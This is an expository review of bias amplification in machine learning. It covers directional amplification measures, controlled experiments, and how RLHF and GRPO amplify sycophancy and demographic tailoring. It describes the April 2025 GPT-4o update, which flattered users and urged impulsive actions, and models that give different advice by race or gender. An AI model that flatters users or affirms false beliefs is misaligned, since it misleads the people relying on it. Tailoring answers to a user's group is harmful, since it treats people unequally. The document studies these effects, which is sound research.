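A model can arrive at too many pictures of "women cooking" in two ways. It may see a woman and wrongly conclude that she is cooking, or see someone cooking and wrongly conclude that the person is a woman. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, point out that the 2017 measure can't distinguish these errors, although they call for different repairs. Their own measure gives a separate score for each. For errors that run from the group to the task, written A → T, it is

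BiasAmp = average over all groups a and tasks t of [yΔ + (1 − y)(−Δ)]

Δ = P(model predicts t | person belongs to a) − P(t is true | person belongs to a)

The switch y is 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. With this switch, a positive score means that an existing link has become stronger, whether that link is positive or negative. For errors from the task to the group (T → A), Δ compares the predicted and true shares of group a among pictures of task t.

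The switch also corrects a fault in the older measure, which assigned an activity to whichever gender had more than half of its pictures. If a collection contains far more men than women, men can be the majority of cooks even though women cook more often. One of the paper's examples has this structure. With men, women and cooking in place of its abstract groups and task, it looks like this:

| | Men | Women |
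|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 90 | 30 |
| Truly cooking | 30 (33%) | 20 (67%) |
| Predicted to be cooking | 0 (0%) | 30 (100%) |
| Δ | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| y (42% of all people cook) | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution to the score | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The model has made the association between women and cooking absolute, and the directional score is 0.33. Under the 2017 measure, cooking counts as a male activity because men are 30 of the 50 cooks. Men's share falls from 60% to zero in the model's predictions, so the measure returns −0.6, a large reduction in bias. The same thing happened with ovens in COCO, which has about two and a half times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the oven pictures, a majority but fewer than their numbers would suggest, so the older measure counted the model's association of ovens with women as a reduction in bias.

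Separating the directions can also change the diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues had reported that training strengthened COCO's association between keyboards and men. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men (0.20%, compared with a true rate of 0.32%) and predicted men too often in pictures of keyboards (78%, compared with a true rate of 70%). The error was in predicting gender, so a developer who collected more pictures of keyboards to improve the object detector would have been working on the wrong part. If the application doesn't need to predict gender, removing that output removes the error.

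Wang and Russakovsky's most telling evidence about the cause came from the published COCO predictions. The model had labelled 75.6% of the pictures as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Without changing the objective, the data or the network, they moved the threshold for answering "man" until the shares matched on a validation set. Amplification by the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001, a much larger drop than the corpus-level constraint had achieved. Most of the measured amplification therefore came from the step that turns scores into labels, as the arithmetic of the cooking pictures would suggest. An average so close to zero can still hide large errors in opposite directions for different objects, so they recommend reporting each pair separately.

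Some recent work uses a simpler score. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which concerns automated scoring of work by English learners, takes the gap between two groups' rates of high scores in the model's output and subtracts the same gap in the human labels. In the earlier hiring example, where a ten-point gap between men and women grew to twenty, the simpler score is 0.10. The directional formula gives 0.05 for the same scorer because it averages over the two groups. With two groups and one outcome, the simpler score is always twice the directional one, so readers need to know which formula was used before comparing published scores.

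### Changing the data and the network one at a time

Photographs of people differ in too many ways to show what makes amplification stronger or weaker. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) therefore created a bias they could control. They took collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and other objects, and randomly assigned each type of object to a positive or a negative class. They then inverted the colours of positive pictures at a rate of ½ − ε and negative ones at a rate of ½ + ε. With ε = 0.3, 20% of the positive and 80% of the negative pictures were inverted. The inverted and unchanged pictures served as the two groups. They trained a network to predict the class and measured A → T amplification on test pictures with the same bias.

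The networks did not amplify bias when ε was zero, since there was none to amplify. At intermediate values they amplified it consistently, and more so as ε increased, until the bias was close to its maximum.

Hall and colleagues varied the network's capacity by changing its depth from 8 to 110 layers, and separately its width and its weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Each time, amplification was high in networks with too little capacity, lowest in those with a moderate amount, and higher again in those with more. They suspect that a small network has to rely on the easiest signal, the inverted colours, while a large one can use both the colours and the object to make its predictions more confident.

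Accuracy kept increasing as networks got deeper and wider, even at sizes where amplification was rising again. The weight decay that gave the best accuracy (about 0.00019) was lower than the one that gave the least amplification (0.00052). A developer who tunes only for accuracy can therefore end up with more amplification than necessary.

A network is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies, for example if fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. As overconfidence rose, amplification fell among low-capacity networks but rose among high-capacity ones. Hall and colleagues describe the overall relation as weak.

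Increasing the training set beyond a certain size reduced amplification. The smallest sets also produced less amplification, but a low score does not mean those models were good. They had probably learned accidental features of a few pictures and had not learned the bias at all.

Amplification was strongest early in training and declined as the network became more accurate. It rose slightly whenever the researchers reduced the size of the training steps.

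The early peak suggested that networks first learn whatever is easiest to recognise. To test this, the researchers swapped the roles of the two signals, so the network predicted whether a picture was inverted, and the type of object served as the group. This time the network reduced the bias early in training. In another experiment, they blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied the strength of each. Networks reduced the bias when the group was hard to see, and amplified it more and more as the group became more visible than the class.

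This is the best controlled evidence on the subject, but it comes from two artificial groups, a yes-or-no label and small pictures. Developers usually can't choose how easy a person's gender or ethnicity is to recognise from an input. They may not be able to measure it without building a predictor of the sensitive attribute, which many would rather avoid.

### Separating the objective from the learning algorithm

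The networks in the depth, width and training-time experiments all minimised the same loss on the same task, but their amplification varied widely, so the loss alone doesn't determine how much amplification occurs. The loss allows amplification because it has no term that penalises using the inverted colours, and early in training, using them is the quickest way to reduce the loss. We can call such an objective incomplete, but how much harm the omission does depends on the network's capacity and the length of training.

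Leino and colleagues isolated the effect of the learning algorithm more cleanly. They generated data with two classes of equal size, for which the best possible classifier has no bias. Each class had one feature that identified it well, and many other, noisy features were weak evidence for class 1. A classifier should give these weak features very little weight, but classifiers trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps on batches of data, gave them too much. The excess weight on each feature was small, but across hundreds of features it was enough to make the classifier assign members of the other class to class 1. In one data set with 1,000 weak features, the classifier predicted class 1 about 24 percentage points too often.

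More training data reduced the excess, so scarce data is one cause. Changing the loss while keeping gradient descent hardly affected the bias. When the researchers kept the logistic loss but switched to another solver, L-BFGS, the bias was weaker and appeared in fewer cases. For a *support vector machine*, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible, gradient descent produced the same kind of bias and a different solver produced little. In these experiments the bias depended on the solver much more than on the loss, the reverse of what the strong reading of the 2021 remark would predict.

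If weak features cause the excess, removing them should reduce it without lowering accuracy. Leino and colleagues kept only the features with the most influence in each direction, choosing the number that gave the least bias without lowering training accuracy. For a network that predicted whether photographed faces were labeled "attractive", the excess fell from 7.7 to 0.2 points and test accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a set of prostate data, the excess fell from 47 to 10 points and accuracy rose from 53% to 90%. On a set of colon data, the excess fell only from 23.1 to 22.6 points.

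Leino and colleagues measured how often a classifier over-predicts a *class*, regardless of which social groups the people in it belong to. Their result applies to unequal treatment of social groups only where the over-predicted class is itself a group, such as women among cooks, or where the weak features are more common in one group than another.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of a related problem with small groups. They write the loss as L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ comes from the majority and L₀ from the minority. If the minority is small and varies little, L₀ contributes so little that almost any step that reduces L also reduces L₁. Training therefore moves first toward a "stereotypical" predictor, which fits the majority and ignores what is distinctive about the minority. They prove that a predictor that fits everyone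 lies close by, but the loss slopes so gently between the two that training can take a long time to reach it.

In their illustration, the minority made up about 3% of a set of pictures. They trained a network on the majority alone, then continued training on all the data. Reaching the predictor that fits everyone took 469 more passes through the data, averaged over 30 runs, although its parameters differed by only 0.6% from those learned on the majority alone. They describe "standard training budgets" as a few hundred passes.

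Whether to blame the objective or the algorithm is partly a matter of choice here. The full loss has a minimum that takes the minority into account, so a developer could say that training stopped too soon. But a loss that averages over people gives a small group little influence, and designers who want equal quality for each group have not included that goal in the loss. *BRIDGE the Gap* attributes the amplification in automated scoring to the same combination of an under-represented group and training that minimises average error. Bachoc and colleagues think a general theory is still largely missing.

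The 2021 remark that amplification "may occur when" an objective is incomplete is defensible as worded. To show that an incomplete objective caused the amplification in a given product, a developer would have to rule out other causes, most of which are easy to test. Adjusting the threshold, for example, takes minutes. If the amplification persists after that, longer training, more data from the smaller group and a different solver, the objective becomes the likelier explanation and changing the target is worth the effort.

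### Reading a score

An amplification score can change when only the random seed changes, as the stereotypes in D'Amour and colleagues' language models did. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of network five times each to predict attributes such as "young" from photographs of celebrities. The three types ranked consistently by accuracy, but their 95% confidence intervals for amplification overlapped, so it was unclear which type was fairest. When they instead varied the ratio of majority to minority pictures, the differences in amplification were clear. In their survey of recent fairness papers from leading conferences, 25 of 48 reported results without error bars.

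Rare combinations add to the noise. If a training set contains three pictures of women with snowboards, one more error changes the score for that pair a lot. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) criticises an existing measure for giving such pairs as much weight as common ones, and proposes leaving out any pair below a minimum count. This makes the average steadier but removes the smallest groups from the audit. The paper adds that if the test set has a different mix of groups and attributes from the training set, the measure counts the difference as amplification by the model. Hall and colleagues avoided this by taking both the true and the predicted shares from the same test pictures.

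The choice of baseline can decide the result entirely. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in pronouns and occupations in sentences, a task with no correct answer, and scored the same outputs against different baselines:

| Baseline for the link between occupation and pronoun | T → A score |
|---|---|
| Equal use of "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
| Equal use of "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 |
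| Frequencies in English Wikipedia | 0.037 |
| US employment statistics for 2016 | −0.125 |

Whether the model amplifies or reduces bias depends on whether one thinks its sentences should reflect an equal world, Wikipedia or the American labour market. Only Wikipedia was part of the model's training data, so the Wikipedia row comes closest to measuring amplification in the usual sense. The confidence interval for that row (±0.031) lies only just above zero.

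Even with an undisputed baseline, a score of zero means only that a system is as biased as its data. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows almost no amplification at nearly all thresholds. Yet at every realistic threshold, it wrongly classifies people as high-risk at very different rates in the two racial groups that Wang and Russakovsky compared. The score also covers only one round of training, so it doesn't measure any growth in bias when a system's decisions are used to train a later system.

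Systems that write text need a different kind of measure, because bias can appear in words that no list of labels contains. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) developed one for image captions. They hide the gendered words, then train a classifier to guess the person's gender from what remains. The model has amplified the bias if the classifier guesses better from the model's captions than from human-written ones, after adjusting for how often each object appears.

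To test their measure, Nair and colleagues selected human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs. In the mildest version, 30 of 50 men by a bed were lying and 20 sitting, and the figures for women were the reverse. In the most extreme, the split was 45 to 5. Two measures designed for labels, including Wang and Russakovsky's, detected no bias in any version. The bias term in the new measure rose from 0.64 to 0.89, close to the 60% and 90% accuracy a person could achieve by guessing gender from the verb alone. An older measure designed for captions detected bias, but its values (0.65, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.72) didn't rise steadily as the split widened. Nair and colleagues designed both the test and the measure that performed best on it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

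Nair and colleagues examined 13 captioning models, three of which (BakLLaVA, LLaVA and Florence) had not been trained on the human captions used as the baseline. They therefore describe those three models' scores as a difference in bias rather than amplification. The same caution applies to any model whose training data outsiders can't inspect. Auditors of language models often instead compare answers to prompts that differ only in a name or a gender.

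## How training on human preferences amplifies bias

The classifiers in the previous section learned from pictures that were already labeled, but chatbot answers don't come with labels for quality. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers is better and train a second model to predict the choice. That model's score becomes the stated objective. This procedure, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. That starting model is the baseline for measuring amplification.

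### From comparisons to an objective

RLHF has four steps.

1. A language model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. Raters pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, so that the answers raters picked get the higher numbers.
4. Developers train the language model to write answers that get high numbers, while keeping it close to its starting behaviour.

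A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. The rater may have picked it because it was accurate, or because it was longer, warmer or closer to what the rater already believed. The reward model therefore gives higher scores for whatever traits the preferred answers tend to share.

For the third step, most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

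P(raters pick y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would fit the raters' choices just as well.

The fourth step maximises

average r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

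The last term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β gives the score more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### What optimisation does to a tilted score

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this objective does to a bias in the scores. They studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false. Their analysis starts from the exact solution of the fourth step:

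π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

Here π_base is the starting model and π_β is the optimised one. The formula multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), and Z rescales the results to add up to 1. This training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. The starting model agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 70%, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction. The share of agreeing answers after training is then

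0.3e^β ÷ (0.3e^β + 0.7)

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 96% |

The scores are the same in every row, and only the pressure changes.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for any trait of an answer. Let g be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the trait's share = Cov(g, exp(βr)) ÷ Z

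where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. A trait spreads if the answers that have it tend to carry large weights. If p is the trait's original share, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it, the change equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z. For the muscle question at β = 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 ÷ 1.52, or 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

Under weak pressure, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the trait spreads if answers with it score higher *on average* than answers without it. This simpler condition, called the mean-gap condition, is easy to check because it only requires scoring some answers of each kind.

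Average scores can mislead under strong pressure, because the exponential gives rare high scores far more weight. Suppose agreeing answers still score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Corrections then average only 0.25, so the mean-gap condition predicts more sycophancy. The share of agreeing answers does rise at first, to 33% at β = 0.25, but it falls to 12% at β = 1 because the few high-scoring corrections now carry most of the weight. Similarly, rare but very high-scoring flattery could increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average.

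The shift also depends on the starting model, because of the factor p(1 − p). Shapira and colleagues point out that a model already confident in the right answer hardly changes, which is true in percentage points. The relative change can still be large. At β = 2, a model that agreed with the muscle claim 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time, and this sevenfold increase would matter in a product with many users.

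Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest score. In the original example, this *best-of-N* method returns an agreeing answer whenever the sample contains one, so the share of agreeing answers is 1 − 0.7ᴺ, which is 51% with two samples, 76% with four and 94% with eight. Shapira and colleagues also derive a covariance formula for this method, in which N replaces β as the measure of pressure.

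### How raters' choices create the tilt

The analysis so far takes the scores as given. To explain where a gap comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, because only these can separate the two groups. For each pair, they compute the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters pick the agreeing answer, and then average over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the gap in mean scores. The one-point gap in the example would arise if raters picked the agreeing answer in 73% of these pairs.

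A much weaker preference would also be enough if the pressure were stronger. If raters picked the agreeing answer only 52.5% of the time, the gap would be 0.1 points, and a pressure of β = 10 would have the same effect as β = 1 with a gap of one point. In this simple case, only the product of the pressure and the gap matters.

Even if raters choose agreement in most comparisons, weak optimisation may not make the model more sycophantic, because the effect depends on the average log-odds, which weight lopsided losses heavily. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the model slightly less sycophantic. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices badly, the average can also have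 the wrong sign unless the bias is larger than the fitting error.

The bias is toward whatever the user has said, not toward one side of a debate. Developers can't remove it by balancing the data politically, because raters may reward agreement with users on both sides.

Shapira and colleagues consider two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with a false belief in the prompt. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive and polite, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief. Or the rater may share the belief and think the correction is wrong. They conjecture that, in the second case, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

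In this account, the reward model predicts raters' choices, as its developers trained it to do. But the objective is incorrect, like that of the care-management algorithm, because it measures approval while the developers want accurate answers. Here, the fourth step also amplifies the bias it receives.

### Testing public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such a tilt, using factual questions from a public test set for sycophancy. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

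The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer and similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. Corrections scored higher on the remaining prompts, where the theory predicts that optimisation makes a model less sycophantic.

The researchers tested this prediction by splitting the prompts by the sign of the gap and applying best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts with a positive gap and decreased on those with a negative one. This is good evidence that the mean gap predicts the direction of the drift, at least when selection happens at the time of answering.

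Their evidence about training is weaker. A published model that had gone through RLHF was more sycophantic than the version its developers started from, as expected. But the researchers compared two existing models and did not train one against the reward models they had measured.

The 30 to 40% figure is also uncertain because the two sets of instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. An instruction to support the user probably produces more confident and encouraging prose. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment and acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect a preference for that style. All three reward models are also small compared with those that large companies use.

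### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described a case from a deployed product in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users noticeably more. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back to an earlier version on 28 April.

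According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update after standard evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tested for sycophancy.

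The episode fits the theory well. Someone who presses thumbs-up has usually written the prompt too, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest in that case. The trials with users were a poor safeguard because they also measured approval. However, OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the additional signal is a plausible but unproven main cause.

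### A penalty that prevents the increase

Replacing biased raters is often impractical, so Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the reward that would stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy. They require the trained model to agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Of the models that meet this condition, they choose the one closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the model ordinary RLHF would have produced.

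They prove that exactly one such model exists and that developers can reach it by subtracting a fixed number of points λ from every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

The penalty reduces the average weight of agreeing answers from m₁ to e^(−βλ)m₁, which equals m₀ at this value of λ. In the muscle example, agreeing answers weigh e^β times as much as corrections, so λ is one point at any pressure. Both kinds of answer then get the same score, and the share of agreeing answers returns to 30%.

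The penalty does not change the order of scores among agreeing answers or among corrections. If raters also liked clear, well-organised writing, the trained model can still learn to write that way.

The guarantee is limited, since a model that agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time before training will still do so afterwards. If corrections already carry more weight, the researchers' formula gives a λ of zero, so the penalty has no effect and ordinary training reduces sycophancy by itself.

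The penalty is hard to apply in practice. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all prompts, which keeps only the average from rising. Both versions require knowing which of a user's beliefs are false and whether an answer endorses them. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. An automatic detector will make mistakes, and training against it may lead the model to exploit them.

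The researchers did not train any model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar measure of agreement from the reward. That experiment supports the general approach, but it remains unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### Different answers for different people

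The covariance formula applies to any trait, so it should apply to a model's tendency to change its answers with a user's race or gender. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, measured this kind of bias during training. They define *counterfactual invariance* as giving equivalent advice, in the same tone, to two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant demographic detail, though names and pronouns in the answers may differ.

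The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts from four public data sets. Of these, 1,636 contrast Black and White people and 946 contrast women and men. One language model wrote the pairs and another reviewed them, under rules that the researchers had developed with domain experts. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the two people should get the same answer. In 379, the person's race or gender should change the answer, for instance because it affects a medical risk. In the other 466, it is reasonable to give either the same answer or different ones.

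To start with as little bias as possible, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter language model, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to a human. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on pairs that call for equal treatment, using Skywork, a public reward model. They divided the data into four parts and rotated which part they held back for testing.

Training used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers. The algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely.

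During training, the model's average reward rose on held-out prompts that mention no demographic detail, so the model was improving by the measure it optimised. But in 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, the person's race and gender had a growing effect on the probability of a "yes". The model also did worse on questions where the correct answer is to treat two groups equally.

Three other language models judged its open-ended answers on four criteria: whether the substance would be the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same abilities, whether the tone was neutral, and whether it avoided needless remarks about race or gender. Scores on all four fell. The judges' agreement on individual answers was only fair after correcting for chance (weighted kappa of 0.26 for these pairs), but the researchers averaged the scores over many answers.

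One well-known test, BBQ, did not detect the change. It uses multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers, and on these the model showed less bias after ordinary training than before. Demir and colleagues conclude that tests with fixed answers can't be used to certify a model whose users mostly ask for free text.

An auditor would expect this result from an objective with a missing attribute, but it does not show that reinforcement learning created the bias from nothing. The fine-tuning data contained no references to people, but Qwen3-4B-Base had already been trained on ordinary text. Reinforcement learning may have brought out associations the model had already learned, as the reweighting formula would suggest.

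### Two biases in one reward model

Demir and colleagues looked for the source of the growth by collecting answers that contain no demographic words. They scored each answer twice, once under each prompt of its pair. Since the answer was identical, any difference in score had to come from the prompt.

| | Race: White prompt minus Black prompt | Gender: male prompt minus female prompt |
|---|---|---|
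| Average difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Comparisons in which the White or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average for answers written to the White or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average for answers written to the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The same answer scores roughly 0.24 points higher for a White or male user. This obvious bias has no effect on training, because GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A shift that applies to all of them disappears when the algorithm subtracts their average.

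The last two rows of the table show a smaller bias that does not disappear. An answer scores relatively better under the prompt for which the model wrote it. This bonus is half the difference between the two rows, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. It rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the user's group, even though all these prompts call for the same answer. By the covariance formula, optimisation makes tailoring more common because tailoring correlates with higher reward.

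An auditor who checked only whether the reward model favours one group would have found the larger bias but missed the one that training amplifies.

### Four altered objectives

Demir and colleagues then tried four changes to the objective, each of which connects the two prompts of a pair during training.

*Response Matching* penalises differences in wording. At each point in an answer, it compares the model's probabilities for the next piece of text under the two prompts and adds the average difference to the loss. The trained model did well on multiple-choice tests but not in free text, where its answers to the two prompts began alike and then diverged. When asked about the role of a female change-management executive, it listed duties such as integrating a "gender perspective" into every initiative. For a male executive, it described general leadership duties and gave reasons why gender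 doesn't matter.

*Reward Symmetrization* scores each answer under both prompts, after swapping words such as "she" and "he", and trains on the average. This reduced stereotypes and differences in tone. But averaging does not penalise unequal scores. For example, an answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which is higher than an answer that scores 5 under both. The model also began adding paragraphs of commentary about race or gender, perhaps because such commentary scores well under either prompt.

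*Reward Expectation Matching* tries to make the average rewards of the two prompts equal by reducing

½(μ − μ′)²

where μ and μ′ are the averages. Its weakness comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which fixes only differences between answers to the same prompt. If the reward model happens to add three points to every answer to one prompt, μ − μ′ changes by three, although the model's behaviour has not changed at all.

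*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* avoids this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. For the female prompt, it rewrites the model's answers to the male prompt so that they refer to a woman, then compares their average reward with that of the original answers to the female prompt. It does the reverse for the male prompt. Any shift in reward specific to a prompt affects both averages equally and cancels out. The judges rated this method highest, and its remaining failures were mostly unnecessary remarks and disclaimers.

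All four versions reached about the same held-out reward as ordinary training, with less growth in bias. The growth in bias under ordinary training was therefore not simply an unavoidable result of better answers. That explanation was plausible because the starting model was consistent but unhelpful, and fuller answers have more room to differ.

Demir and colleagues report that every method slowed the growth in bias but none prevented it. With Reward Expectation Matching, race and gender ended up affecting yes-or-no decisions far more than they had in the starting model. When the researchers trained on a mixture of prompts, including some where the demographic detail properly matters, both methods they tried left this effect at the same level as ordinary training did. Reassuringly, the models trained on the mixture still used demographic information where an answer needed it.

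Doubling the correction's weight in the transformed version further reduced the effect on yes-or-no decisions, but it also lowered the reward, the accuracy on questions about equal treatment, and the judges' scores.

The difference from the sycophancy penalty may explain part of this. Shapira and colleagues assume a perfect detector of the bias and set their penalty large enough to keep the bias from rising. Demir and colleagues had no detector for unequal advice, so they equalised rewards or word probabilities and gave the correction a fixed weight. Two sets of answers can earn the same average reward and still contain different advice.

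A caption in the paper by Demir and colleagues describes the amplification as "a side effect of training language models with reinforcement learning". The wording is close to what Saisubramanian and colleagues suggested in 2021, but Demir and colleagues use the phrase in passing and do not define it.

### Opinions and dialects in reward models

Other researchers have examined what reward models score highly without using them to train a language model. Their findings show which biases optimisation could amplify, but not whether it does.

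Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions of seven public reward models with those of American survey respondents. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers to a survey question into percentages, then measured how far these were from the percentages of each demographic group that chose each answer. The overall match depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was fairly consistent across the seven, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education most closely.

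This consistency matters because the fourth step of RLHF depends on which answers score higher than others. Developers who switched from one of these reward models to another might therefore still favour much the same groups. The consistency varied by attribute, with correlations ranging from 0.91 across income groups to only 0.05 for US citizenship. The reward models differed more in which stereotypes they showed. Elle also tried to steer the scores towards a chosen group through the prompt, but this was not enough to overcome the biases.

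The evidence on dialect is mixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and on what they call White Mainstream English. They translated the prompts and answers in 1,843 existing comparisons into African American Language, using rules that speakers had checked. After translation, the reward models identified the better answer four percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. When a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the question was in African American Language.

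All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream versions of the translated answers. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Neither test is conclusive. The rule-based translations can sound unnatural, which may partly explain their low scores. The human texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which these models are not built to score.

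Their most relevant test for amplification held the prompt fixed. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models gave higher scores to a reply in mainstream English than to the same reply in the user's own dialect. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so a shift that affects all their scores equally cancels out, but this preference would not, and it would push a chatbot towards mainstream English. It is less clear whether users would object. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

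Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that the dialect reward models favor varies with the type of problem. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in standard American English and once with it in African American English. On average, the standard version scored higher for problems about algorithms (by 0.43 points), and the African American English version scored higher for logic (0.08) and planning (0.14). The small difference for mathematics was not statistically significant, and all the effects were weak relative to the spread of scores. In one family of reward models, the average preference reversed when developers built the reward model on an instruction-tuned language model instead of a base model.

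When Elle scored words on their own, words found only in the dialect texts scored higher than words found only in the standard texts. A developer who looked for prejudice in a reward model's scores on single words would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who looked at its scores on algorithm problems.

If a bias changes sign with the task, a penalty that always pushes in one direction will reduce it on some tasks and increase it on others. But Elle compared scores across two prompts, and the experiment by Demir and colleagues shows that a gap between prompts need not affect training, because the part that applies equally to every answer cancels out. To predict what a chatbot would learn, a developer would have to score several answers to the same dialect prompt and see whether their ranking changes.

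## How a deployed system's decisions feed bias back into its data

Training usually takes its data as given. Once a system is in use, however, its decisions can affect which records its developers collect, and the next version learns from those records. If Dₜ is the data set at round t and θₜ is the system trained on it, then

θₜ = the system with the lowest average loss on Dₜ

Dₜ₊₁ = the data that people collect while θₜ is in use

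The stated objective is incomplete because it measures loss on current records but has no term for how the system's decisions affect the records it will later learn from. Two systems can therefore have the same loss even if one of them will distort future data. A disparity that looks minor after one round of training can grow over many rounds. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to address such feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release.

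### Patrols and the incidents they record

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crimes will happen, and police departments send patrols accordingly. Some records come from residents' reports, but others exist only because an officer was there to notice something. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models the second kind as an urn of coloured balls.

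Each colour stands for a district, A or B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends its patrol to that district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers an incident, which happens with probability a in district A and b in district B, the department adds another ball of the same colour. When A's share of the balls is p, the chance of adding an A ball that day is pa, and the chance of adding a B ball is (1 − p)b. District A's expected share of the new balls is therefore

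pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

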